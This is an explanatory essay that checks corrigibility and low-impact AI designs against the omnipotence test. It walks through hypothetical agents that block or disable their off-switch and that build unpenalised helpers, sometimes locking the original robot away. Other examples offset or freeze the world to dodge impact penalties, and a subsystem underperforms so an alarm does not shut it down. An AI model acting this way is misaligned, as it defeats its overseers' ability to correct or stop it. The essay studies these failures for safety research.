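Yudkowsky considers making the AI believe that it can't learn about its goal by watching people, but then it would also learn nothing from watching them reach for the button. He also considers giving it a doubt that no observation could settle, but it would then act on the average of the possibilities. For example, if it thought that either paperclips or staples were valuable and could never find out which, it would fill half the universe with each. That would probably score better on average than anything people would do after shutting it down.

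### An AI that knows what people want

A good reply to this argument is that an AI that knew what people wanted, and wanted it too, might not need to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even this AI could cause a disaster if it lacked some fact that a person knew, so it might still need an off switch. But an omniscient AI lacks no facts, so the reply holds under the omnipotence test, and the AI does what is best even though it stops deferring.

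This requires the AI to draw the right conclusions from its evidence. Even if it knew every fact about people's behaviour, brains and history, it would still need a rule for getting from those facts to what it should count as good for them, and its designers have to supply that rule. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that means to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about people's preferences and eager to learn them, but only their preferences about colour.

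Soares and colleagues had already given a similar example in 2015. An AI's goal is to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI has an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging them.

Yudkowsky accepts that with the right rule, designers could let the AI improve itself at any speed and expect it to end up with human values. The rule might also be much shorter than a full description of those values. But he says that as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed. Whether the off-switch game passes the omnipotence test therefore depends on whether the rule is right. The AI's uncertainty can make it cooperate while people still know better than it does, but doesn't correct a wrong rule.

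### Agents that cannot learn about interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong took another approach in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. An operator can interrupt such an agent by forcing it to do something else for a while. They wanted to keep the agent from learning to avoid these interruptions.

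Suppose a robot can take a corridor to a reward of 10 or a side route to a reward of 8. Half the time, someone stops it in the corridor and it gets nothing. A method called SARSA estimates the value of a place from what the agent actually does next. It would rate the corridor at about 5, so the robot would learn to take the side route, where nobody stops it. Q-learning assumes that the agent will always take the best available action next, so it keeps rating the corridor at 10 and the robot keeps using it.

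According to Arbital's summary, Orseau and Armstrong found that Q-learning is already interruptible, and that a small change makes SARSA interruptible too. They also proved that some of these agents still learn to do their tasks as well as possible in the long run, despite the interruptions.

The Q-learning robot accepts interruptions only because its method has no way to represent them. According to Arbital, the paper's result covers only agents that don't reason about themselves or change their own code, though press reports treated it as a general solution to the off-switch problem. Arbital also doubts that an artificial general intelligence would remain unable to represent interruptions. An omniscient agent would know that interruptions reduce its reward, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

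### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford, studied agents that do understand their off-switch. The paper's three theorems cover many agents besides expected-utility maximisers.

The first starts from six conditions, including that the agent plans at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and doesn't care about button-tampering for its own sake. Any agent that meets all six will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers a press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that many agents plausibly expect to do more good by staying on, so under these conditions they seem likely to prevent shutdown.

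The second theorem shows that useful agents can rarely avoid having such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that might run for a short or a long time and discover between 0 and 5 facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3 facts, it must prefer a long run with 4 facts to the short run with 3. Repeating this reasoning shows that it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

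The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent prefers discovering 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow to discovering 5 on each day, and prefers discovering 5 on each day to discovering 5 today and then shutting down. It must then prefer 4 today and 8 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it is willing to give up a fact today to keep running tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent needs some patience to be useful.

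Designers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts they could ever be confident that the training had worked. "Tampering" is a complicated concept, and the dislike would have to be strong enough to outweigh everything the agent might gain.

### Removing preferences between shutdown times

An agent that won't tamper with its shutdown button must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so a designer can use the theorems to look for a condition to drop. Utility indifference violates the condition that a preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Thornley's own proposal violates completeness, the condition that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

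Someone choosing between two very different careers may have no preference, even if one of them paid an extra £10 a year. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Someone who was exactly indifferent would choose the career with the extra £10. Thornley wants agents to have preferential gaps between any two runs of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in runs of equal length, but it would have no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 5.

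Thornley suggests training such an agent by reducing its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent then earns the most reward by choosing between lengths at random, which Thornley takes as evidence that it has no preference between them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this may make the agent perform worse, and that the agent would treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of still running after the command. If it compares long histories only with other long histories, it judges each plan by how well it would go if the agent kept running, and ignores how unlikely that is. It might therefore put real effort into preparing to carry on after a shutdown command.

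Omnipotence also creates a difficulty for designs that give an agent no preference about how long it runs. Such an agent has no reason to give up anything it values in order to run longer, which is enough to keep it from resisting shutdown as long as resisting would require giving something up. An omnipotent agent can block the shutdown button without giving up anything, and its lack of preference doesn't stop it from doing so.

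A shutdown button protects people only if someone presses it in time. An omnipotent agent could do irreversible harm before then, so it might not need to block the button. Utility indifference and safe interruptibility have the same weakness. Requiring the agent to get approval before every action would avoid it.

### Nayebi's ranked goals

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, designed an agent of this kind. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward signal can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment that offers the agent an off action, a way to tamper with its rewards, and catastrophes that its rewards wrongly favour. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority:

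1. Wait for approval before acting.
2. Leave the off-switch as usable as it was.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

Each goal has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that success on the task can't make up for failure on a safety goal. For example, suppose task scores run from −10 to 10, and any irreversible action loses at least half a point on the fourth goal. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the first goal and acting without approval scores −1, so acting loses the agent 2 × 73 = 146 points. The most it could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task together is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 points, so it waits.

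*The Oversight Game* notes that Nayebi's method doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about its goal. Even an omniscient agent can be sure that its plan is good and that the person will wrongly reject it, and still do better by waiting. Of the designs discussed here, only this one has been proven to keep an omniscient agent deferential, at least in a single-round game.

### What the proof does not guarantee

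An agent can wait for approval and still do harm, because the person may approve a bad plan. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. To show that the agent is also beneficial, Nayebi assumes an overseer who stops it whenever the plan looks harmful on the information available. If the agent is strongly uncontainable, a harmful plan may not look harmful. The third goal stops the agent from lying about the plan. Nayebi relies on the fourth goal to block statements that are true but misleading, and this depends heavily on how well that goal measures side effects.

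In practice, the agent would have to learn these goals from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of failure is small if the errors in the learned goals are small in every situation the agent could reach. A weak agent might stay in situations like those in its training data, but an omnipotent one could reach any situation, including the one where its learned version of "wait for approval" is most wrong.

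The conditions of the guarantee for agents that act over many rounds also limit the discount factor, γ, which is how much the next round counts compared with the present one. Nayebi requires the safety margin for each protected goal to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the first four weights. The fourth goal's margin is always smaller than its weight, while the total is more than four times that weight. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 1/9. Increasing the weights doesn't help, because the total increases with them.

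The multi-round theorem therefore covers only agents that value the next round at less than a ninth of the present one. Such an agent would hardly ever sacrifice anything now for a later benefit, and Thornley's third theorem is about the patience that useful agents need. The single-round result doesn't have this restriction.

Nayebi also considers what happens if someone hacks the agent and replaces its goals. No program can determine in every case whether a hacked agent will ever misbehave, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem, but Nayebi proves that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi calls the framework "implementable" in the 2025 version, but says in the workshop version, published in February 2026, that it is not a turn-key solution for current language models.

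### How the designs compare

The table shows what happens to each design when an AI can know and do everything. Verdicts marked "inferred" come from applying the omnipotence test to the design, and the others come from the sources named.

| Design | What it assumes the AI cannot know or do | Result without that assumption | Whose verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed correction | Change how much its task is worth | It has a reason to block or press the button again | Soares and colleagues |
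| Utility indifference | Build machines that ignore the button | It builds them if they are even slightly more convenient | Soares and colleagues |
| Utility indifference | Reach its goal's best outcome before a press | It fails if that outcome is harmful | Inferred |
| Off-switch game, wrong rule for learning values | Judge plans better than people, or learn what they know by other means | It stops deferring and pursues the wrong goal | Yudkowsky |
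| Off-switch game, right rule for learning values | Nothing, once it is omniscient | It stops deferring but does what people want, so it passes | Inferred from Yudkowsky's condition |
| Safe interruptibility | Understand interruptions or change its own code | The guarantee no longer applies | Arbital |
| No preference between shutdown times | Resist shutdown for free, or do harm before a press | Nothing prevents either, so it fails | Inferred |
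| Ranked goals, single round, exact goals | Nothing, as far as waiting is concerned | It still waits for approval | Nayebi |
| Ranked goals, learned from data | Find situations where the learned goals are wrong, or harmful plans that people would approve | It may act without approval, or get approval for harm, so it fails | Inferred |

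## Which low-impact designs survive the test?

Low-impact designs are meant to limit the harm that an agent can do before anyone presses a shutdown button.

Arbital's *Safe impact measure* gives a reason to think that limiting an AI's impact could be easier than teaching it what people value. The things people care about belong to a larger and simpler category, roughly everything that happens on a scale big enough to be worth modelling, so limiting changes to that category would also limit changes to them. For example, a robot that leaves nearly everything in a house as it found it will spare a vase even if it doesn't know the vase has sentimental value.

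The page supports this with a thought experiment. If aliens with very different minds built a measure of big effects, people would probably consider it safe too, but a list of effects the aliens thought were bad would be much less useful to people.

A safe impact measure has to register every change that people might care about, but it must also rate some useful plans as low-impact. Ideally, according to Arbital, it would pass the omnipotence test, meaning that even an AI with perfect control over every particle could not greatly influence the future while keeping its measured impact small.

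### A penalty for distance from doing nothing

Counting the things an action affects doesn't work, because every action affects almost everything. A one-gram weight on Earth pulls the Moon towards it with an acceleration of about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Arbital therefore considers a measure of how far an action moves the world from where it would otherwise have been:

penalty(π) = λ × E[distance between (o | π₀) and (o | π)]

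Here π is the policy the AI is considering, π₀ is the null action, and o is the resulting outcome. The penalty rate λ determines how much impact matters compared with the task. Nobody has the general notion of distance that the formula assumes, which would have to work whether the AI models the world as atoms, quarks or chess moves.

Suppose the penalty rate is 0.05 and the AI is choosing between two ways of painting cars. With its first, simple model of the world, it prefers the careful plan. It then learns that even a brushstroke will eventually change the position of every molecule in the atmosphere, because weather is chaotic. Every plan except doing nothing is now at the maximum distance of 100.

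| Plan | Value of the task | Distance at first | Score at first | Score when every plan is at distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 2 | 9.9 | 5 |
| Sweeping | 12 | 50 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sweeping plan now scores 7 and the careful plan 5. The penalty is the same for both, so it no longer affects the choice between them. No penalty rate would make the AI choose the careful plan. At a higher rate of 0.2, for example, each plan would lose 20 points and the AI would do nothing.

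The AI only has to know that its actions will change next year's hurricanes for this failure to occur, even if it can't predict or steer them. If it can steer one, doing so adds nothing to its impact penalty, because its actions were going to change the air's movement anyway.

One possible repair is to count only the effects the AI can foresee. Arbital objects that the AI might then treat releasing a poison as acceptable if it didn't know who would be hurt.

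A penalty can also be so strong that the AI attends to nothing else. Yudkowsky noticed that the denominator of an impact penalty someone had written on a whiteboard could get very close to zero in some imaginable universes, which would make the penalty enormous. An AI with this penalty would spend all its effort reducing tiny chances of incurring it. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million points lowers the expected score by 100 points, far more than either painting plan is worth.

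### Offsetting, stasis and the backup AI

The distance formula has another problem even when it can distinguish between plans. It rewards the AI for making the world resemble one in which the AI did nothing, even if that means undoing the benefits of its work. Researchers call this offsetting. For example, an AI that cures cancer lowers the death rate, so it can reduce its penalty by killing enough people to bring the rate back up.

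If the designer exempts everything that follows from completing the task, and the AI paints the cars pink with self-replicating machines, the replication is exempt too. To distinguish the replication from an effect like drivers noticing their pink cars, the AI would need human values, which a low-impact design was meant to work without.

One proposal discussed on Arbital is to allow only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the new colour, and very few release replicating machines. However, if the task is to shut down a nuclear power station, people want the AI to let less radioactivity escape than is typical.

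Even if designers can't solve this in general, they could list the permitted side effects of a particular task and tell the AI to minimise the rest. They could also use the measure to sort a plan's effects by size, so that operators check the largest ones first. This use relies less on the measure because a person makes the final decision, but the measure must still find every large effect.

A related problem is that the penalty rewards stasis. Suppose that news of the pink cars would move the world a distance of 30, which brings a penalty of 1.5 points at a rate of 0.05. If the AI can suppress the news and bring the total distance down to 10, it gains a point. Arbital's more extreme examples include an AI that alters its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never acted, and one that spreads across galaxies to keep everything in its expected place. An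 AI that expects to do several tasks might also build a weather-control system during the first one, so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed utility indifference, noticed a different problem with two AIs. Suppose they share a task, and either would do all of it if the other stopped. Each compares the world with one in which it does nothing, finds that the other AI would have produced almost the same result, and concludes that it has almost no impact, even though together they may have a very large one. A single AI could create the same situation by building a backup before it starts work.

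### Low impact as a way to make dangerous goals safe

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped that a low-impact requirement could make even a dangerous goal safe in a powerful AI. Told to make paperclips, such an AI would make a few more than people would have made otherwise, and leave the rest of the world alone. They wrote its utility function as

U = u − μR

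where u is the ordinary goal, R is the impact penalty and μ is the penalty rate. They gave u an upper limit that the AI could get close to fairly easily, but gave R none. This prevents the AI from accepting a catastrophic impact in return for an even larger number of paperclips.

The proposed baseline is the world in which the AI never switches on. To make this a real possibility, the start signal would pass through an unstable gas that had a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI would then compare its predictions for X (the signal arrives) and ¬X (it doesn't).

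Comparing predictions partly solves the problem of chaos. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who changes the result of a very close election because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. The result is important, but the AI couldn't have predicted that apricots would favour either candidate, so it gives each result the same probability with or without the breakfast. Armstrong and Levinstein want the breakfast to count as low impact.

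They suggested four ways to measure the difference between the two sets of predictions:

- **Many variables.** The AI predicts millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference between P(V | X) and P(V | ¬X) for any combination of values V. The hope is that the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them.
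- **Importance.** The AI considers a large set of utility functions, including ones that resemble human values, and works out how much each one's expected score depends on whether the AI was switched on.
- **Detectability.** An ideal observer receives random pieces of evidence from, say, 50 years in the future. The measure is the share of the evidence the observer needs before one case looks more than ten times as likely as the other.
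- **Shape.** A powerful AI would probably steer the future towards a narrow range of outcomes, so the AI compares the overall shapes of the two probability distributions.

Armstrong and Levinstein's third formula needs a correction. As written, its value rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, so subtracting it would reward the AI for leaving more traces. The fourth measure is the least transparent. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI might produce a distribution that has the right shape but is concentrated on worlds that suit its goal.

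### Where this design depends on the AI's limits

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the many-variables measure benefits from the AI's limitations. If the AI has trouble predicting a quantity, its two probabilities for that quantity will be close together, and accidental effects will look small, as they should. But an omniscient AI knows the exact value of every variable in both cases, so if even one of them differs, R takes its maximum value of 1. The AI's plans then all have the same penalty, as the car painter's did.

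Unlimited power defeats the measure in the opposite way. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values. R would then be zero, whatever the AI did to things that weren't on the list. They intended the measure to catch the AI before it took control. The design therefore fails the omnipotence test, though it might still restrain an AI that had to disturb some of the variables on its way to power.

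Taylor and colleagues' (2016) research agenda on aligning advanced machine-learning systems calls a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends critically on a system's ignorance of a discoverable fact or its inability to find a particular strategy. The many-variables measure depends on both. It could still be useful temporarily if designers had good evidence that the AI was far from controlling the variables.

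### Getting useful work out of a low-impact AI

If the penalty weight μ is large enough, the AI does nothing. A designer could start there and reduce μ until the AI begins to act, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no value of μ that makes the AI both safe and useful. If people notice that the AI did something, they may talk about it, and that could affect economic policy or future AI research. An AI that can foresee this must either do nothing or accept a large impact.

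They therefore looked for ways to permit one particular effect. The simplest is to exempt the AI's message to its operators from the penalty. This limits the danger to the message, but the message itself can still be dangerous.

A more careful version has the AI choose one of a thousand stocks. If the AI isn't switched on, a random choice takes its place and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the best performer. The AI is allowed to make that result much more likely, as long as it keeps the world similar to the one in which the random choice happened to be right.

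They also described how two AIs could deflect an asteroid with a laser. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each is built to optimize only for the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser will miss, so each AI can give its correct coordinate and still count as having low impact. Because both are in fact running, the laser gets both coordinates and deflects the asteroid. The design deliberately uses the kind of blind spot that the backup problem exposes. It stops working if the AIs can see each other, because each would then have to explain away the evidence that the other was running.

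Armstrong and Levinstein list further weaknesses. The AI might find a loophole that people missed. It calculates the penalty with its own prediction system, so it might change the penalty by modifying that system or the software that prepares its inputs. They argue more generally that an agent will try to change any goal that is not a true utility function, and R is not one. Finally, a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. Making the AIs indifferent to one another would deal with this case, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer who keeps adding repairs will stop when they can't think of more objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

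### Testing penalties in small simulated worlds

Researchers at DeepMind later turned some of these worries into experiments. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided an impact penalty into two parts, so that they could find out which part caused which kind of bad behaviour. The first part is the baseline, the state with which the agent compares the present one. The second is the deviation measure, which determines how far apart the two states are. At each step the agent receives

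task reward − β × d(present state; baseline state)

where d is the deviation measure and β is the penalty rate. The rate should be high enough to stop the agent breaking a vase to save a few steps, but low enough to let it break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

In the experiments, agents learned by trial and error in worlds made of a few squares. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the baseline is the starting state, the agent removes the dish. The starting state can't be restored once the person has eaten the sushi, so the agent prevents the meal to avoid the penalty.

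Comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted removes this incentive, since the person eats the sushi in that world too. But it creates an incentive for offsetting. In a second test, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. An intact vase counts as a deviation because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

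Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems with a baseline that updates at every step. The agent compares the result of its last action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step only. It receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, at the moment it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking the vase later. To catch delayed effects, the agent also compares how the two states would develop if it then did nothing. It therefore receives a penalty for putting a vase on a moving belt, even though the vase is still intact at the time.

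The moving baseline also removes one reason for the agent to repair its mistakes. Suppose the agent opens a window and the wind is about to blow a vase off a shelf. The agent already received the penalty for breaking the vase when it opened the window, and closing the window doesn't cancel that penalty. Designers who want the agent to make such repairs would have to give it a separate incentive.

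### Relative reachability

The choice of deviation measure matters too. Earlier methods measured whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so it already incurs the maximum penalty of 1. Breaking a hundred incurs the same penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others.

Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how many possible states the agent's actions put out of reach:

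d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum covers all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never reach x. The designer can choose whether longer routes count for less. The result is the average loss of reachability, and gains in reachability don't reduce it.

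For example, suppose a room has 20 arrangements, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing. A box blocks its way. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can still reach 18 arrangements, but if it pushes the box into a corner, where the box will be stuck, it can reach only 8. If we ignore route length, relative reachability gives penalties of 2/20 = 0.1 and 12/20 = 0.6, so the agent has a reason to push the box to the right. The older measure gives a penalty of 1 in both cases if neither push lets the agent restore the baseline exactly.

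In the experiments, agents with the older measure failed a similar box puzzle under every baseline. With the moving baseline, agents using relative reachability avoided all three faults: interfering with the sushi, putting the vase back, and ignoring the difference between small and large damage. Krakovna and colleagues regard this as a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent, and don't claim to have solved the side-effects problem.

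These results show that the three faults follow from particular design choices, which a designer can change. They are weaker evidence that the method would work outside a simulation. A small grid has few enough possible states to list, but a real kitchen has far too many. The average also depends on how the designer describes the states, so if the description leaves out the vase, there is no penalty for breaking it.

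### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner and co-authors developed a related method called attainable utility preservation. Instead of asking which states an agent can reach, it asks how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Krakovna and colleagues write the penalty as

d(s; s′) = (1/M) × Σᵣ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

The sum covers M reward functions r, which the designer can choose almost arbitrarily. V_r(s) is the most reward of type r that the agent could collect from state s. Pushing the box into a corner makes it impossible to do well on any goal that requires the box to be elsewhere, so this measure also favours pushing the box to the right. In the experiments, the measure avoided the same three faults when combined with the moving baseline.

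The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it penalises an agent for becoming more powerful, which standard relative reachability does not. The two parts are interchangeable, so a designer could also penalise gains in reachability.

The coffee robot shows why gains matter. Its probability of delivering the coffee is 0.855 if it leaves its off-switch alone and 0.95 if it disables the switch. Suppose the penalty covers several other goals, each of which the robot would certainly achieve if nobody switched it off. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will press the switch, so disabling it raises the robot's probability of achieving each goal from 0.9 to 1, a deviation of 0.1. The penalty for fetching the coffee is the same either way, so it can be left out of the comparison. With a penalty rate of 1, disabling the switch is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which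 is less than 0.855, so the robot leaves it alone. With a rate of 0.9, disabling the switch is worth 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86, so the robot disables it.

### Building a helper that the penalty does not cover

One question on Arbital is whether an agent built by a low-impact AI would also have low impact. Under attainable utility preservation, it might not, because the penalty depends on what the original agent could achieve, and the new agent can affect the world without changing that.

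Suppose the coffee robot could build a powerful helper that will fetch coffee by any available means. If the helper obeyed the robot's orders, the robot could do much better on all its other goals, so it would incur a large penalty. The robot could instead build a helper that secures the coffee but keeps the robot's prospects on every other goal the same as they would have been without the helper. The helper might do this by ignoring most of the robot's orders, or even by locking the robot in a cupboard from time to time. Because the robot's abilities don't change, it incurs no penalty, even though it has built a powerful machine that has no impact penalty of its own.

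Relative reachability is even easier to get around, since it doesn't penalize gains in reachability. The robot can build an obedient helper without penalty, provided that the helper doesn't put any states out of reach.

The designer could forbid the robot to build helpers, but would then have to define a helper. The robot might hire a contractor, adapt an existing program or persuade somebody else to build a helper, which is the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy again. Measuring what people can achieve, instead of what the robot can, would detect more of the damage, but the designer would then have to describe people and their abilities in a way that a clever agent couldn't exploit.

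Turner has since rejected an assumption behind this line of work, that a reward function specifies the goal of the agent trained on it. Turner now argues that rewards change a system during training without necessarily becoming its goal. If so, subtracting an impact penalty from the reward may influence what a system learns, but doesn't ensure that the system avoids impact. The formulas would still describe an ideal agent that maximises the penalised reward, but developers would need separate evidence that they had trained such an agent.

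### Which failures require great power

Both of these later penalties fail the omnipotence test in their basic form, because an omnipotent agent would never incur them. Such an agent can reach any state from any other, so nothing it does puts a state out of reach, and the relative reachability penalty is always zero. It can also achieve every other goal equally well from any state, so its attainable utility doesn't change. It could destroy a city without penalty because it could rebuild it.

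The penalty would start to weaken long before that. An agent that can mend a broken vase perfectly will treat breaking one as reversible, even if it never mends it. A designer can count slow or difficult repairs as a partial loss, but repairs become quicker as the agent becomes more capable.

One version of attainable utility preservation avoids the final failure by comparing every penalty with that of a small reference action, such as making a single paperclip. If the reference action has no measurable penalty, the agent must do nothing. An omnipotent agent would find that making a paperclip changed none of its abilities, so it would stop. This version passes the omnipotence test, but only because the rule stops the agent when the measurement has broken down completely. An agent that was very powerful but not omnipotent would still measure a tiny penalty for the paperclip and keep acting.

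The other failures require very different amounts of knowledge and power:

| Failure | What the agent needs | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with the sushi | The ability to move a dish | Small simulated worlds |
| Putting the vase back | The ability to move a vase | Small simulated worlds |
| Ignoring the size of the damage | The ability to push a box | Small simulated worlds |
| Every plan has the maximum penalty | Knowledge that its actions change the weather | Thought experiment, no unusual power needed |
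| Backup AI | A second AI with the same task | Thought experiment, no unusual power needed |
| Helper outside the penalty | The ability to build or obtain a capable machine | Thought experiment, less than omnipotence needed |
| Holding billions of variables in place, or freezing galaxies | Control over most of the world | Thought experiment, near-omnipotence needed |
| No action ever reduces its options | The ability to undo anything | Follows from the formulas at omnipotence |

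The omnipotence test would miss the first failure in the table, which was found by testing in small worlds. An omnipotent agent has no reason to save the sushi, because it can recreate the dish after the person has eaten it. In the last row, imagining unlimited power reveals a fault that testing in small worlds would have missed.

### Should people define impact or let the AI learn it?

All these designs begin with a definition of impact that a person wrote. The AI could instead learn which changes people would object to. One critic argued for this in the comments on Arbital's page about low impact, in terms very close to Christiano's. The AI would avoid any change that it predicted a person would call problematic.

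This critic's main argument was that learning should do at least as well as a separate impact measure. Suppose an AI can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and 1 per cent of big changes are important. A reasonable learner will then predict objections at least as accurately as one that gives every big change a 1 per cent chance of being important, because it can use size as a clue without being told to. The critic also thought it unlikely that low impact had a neat theoretical definition, and that learning systems had a much better record than hand-written rules.

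The reply in Arbital's comments, presumably by Yudkowsky since its writer planned to edit the page, raises the problem of limited attention. Suppose ten people check the AI's plans, and each can do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the AI gives a catastrophic effect such a low probability of being a problem that it comes 1,000th on the list, nobody will look at it.

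The reply also questions how the AI would generalise. A system trained on people's judgements might learn a peculiar version of "problematic" that fits all its training examples but fails when the AI has more options, much as an image classifier can mistake a pattern of static for an object. If people understood the core of low impact, they could check whether the AI had learned the right thing.

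The critic's 1 per cent argument is sound for average accuracy, but a planner looks for the plan that scores best, which may be one the learned predictor gets wrong. If the predictor recognises 9,999 out of every 10,000 harmful plans and the planner considers a million harmful plans, about 100 will get past the predictor, and the planner will choose one of them if it scores best on the task. KataGo had a similar weakness: it played very well on average but lost to programs that had searched for its mistakes. However, a planner can search for flaws in a handwritten measure just as well, and so far people have found flaws in every such measure described here. Being able to read a measure's definition makes its flaws easier to find in advance, but doesn't remove them.

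An omniscient AI would predict exactly what people would say about each plan, but it would still inherit their mistakes. If people would approve a harmful plan because they couldn't see what was wrong with it, the AI would correctly predict their approval and go ahead. A learned measure therefore passes the omnipotence test only if people would judge every plan the AI might choose correctly, and strong cognitive uncontainability is a reason to doubt that they would.

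Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar argument in Arbital's comments, about a list of problems Yudkowsky had drawn up. Christiano thought that how hard these concepts are to learn was an empirical question. He also argued that turning them into learning problems would make vague philosophical questions precise. Researchers could work first on whatever learning couldn't handle, and leave the problems it might solve to people with better algorithms.

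Yudkowsky (2016), in *To the extent we can set*, replied that the experiments might not settle the question in time. If simple systems learned badly, Christiano could expect more predictive power to fix them. If they learned well, Yudkowsky could object that the test problems were too similar to the training problems, and that nobody had tested the step to a much more capable system. Yudkowsky also thought people were likely to die if they used a system without understanding, at least in the abstract, how it needed to work. He still did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

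## Was the bar too high?

Most proposed shutdown and low-impact designs fail the omnipotence test. The few that pass depend on generous assumptions, such as that the designer has written the agent's goals exactly right. Either the designs are poor or the test is too strict.

Whether the bar was too high depends partly on what people use the test for. A designer can use it to find flaws, by imagining what would go wrong if the AI were omnipotent. A research group can use it to rank problems, and work first on those that make its designs fail the test. A company or government can use it to decide which systems to deploy, and reject every one that fails. Yudkowsky encourages the first two uses by calling every predicted failure a bug, and comes close to the third by making the first line of defence a "reasonable expectation" that the AI would pass. But someone could reject the test as a rule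 for deployment and still find it useful for design.

### When one part of a system outgrows another

In the comments on the omnipotence test, Christiano objected that an AI may consist of many subsystems and the world may contain many AIs. He asked whether a design had to stay safe even if only one of these became omniscient. He thought this would be a nice property, but "pretty ambitious".

Suppose one part of an AI proposes plans and another part checks them. If only the proposer becomes omniscient, it can find harmful plans that the checker will approve. Christiano did not expect a large gap in ability between the two parts to go unnoticed in normal operation, because the AI systems that design new AI systems would detect it. He also anticipated the argument that if a design fails when the gap is large enough, nobody should trust the real gap to be small, but he did not find it compelling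 when designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be.

The reply, presumably by Yudkowsky, was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or suspend itself. Designers can build such an alarm if they know how large a gap is safe, and they have little reason for confidence otherwise. However, the alarm has to measure the stronger part's ability, and that part might do badly on purpose if a high score would get it shut down.

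In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, called this property robustness to relative scale. A design has it if its safety doesn't depend on its parts being similarly powerful. He also described robustness to scaling up, meaning that safety doesn't depend on the AI staying below some level of power. One way to check for this is to imagine that the AI fully maximises whatever it is optimising, which is close to the omnipotence test.

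A design is robust to scaling down if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being powerful enough. This requirement covers failures that the omnipotence test misses. Garrabrant's example is an AI that does only what it predicts people would approve of. This works if its predictions are perfect, but errors can compound when it builds one prediction on another. If each of 100 predictions has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

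Garrabrant wanted to explain these ideas, not to persuade people to insist on them. He allowed that people might knowingly build an AGI that isn't robust to scale, but thought they should at least realise they were doing it. This standard is more lenient than Yudkowsky's because designers need only admit that their design stops being safe at some level of power. Garrabrant was still very worried by proposals that didn't seem strongly robust, partly because he expected large, rapid gains in capability.

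Christiano replied that he cared less about scaling down, because developers can test whether a component is well above the level below which the system would fail. He was ambivalent about relative scale. His own scheme probably needed to assume only that a single training update, a small adjustment to a neural network's internal numbers, doesn't make the network much better. Under that assumption, if each version supervises the next, the gap between them stays small.

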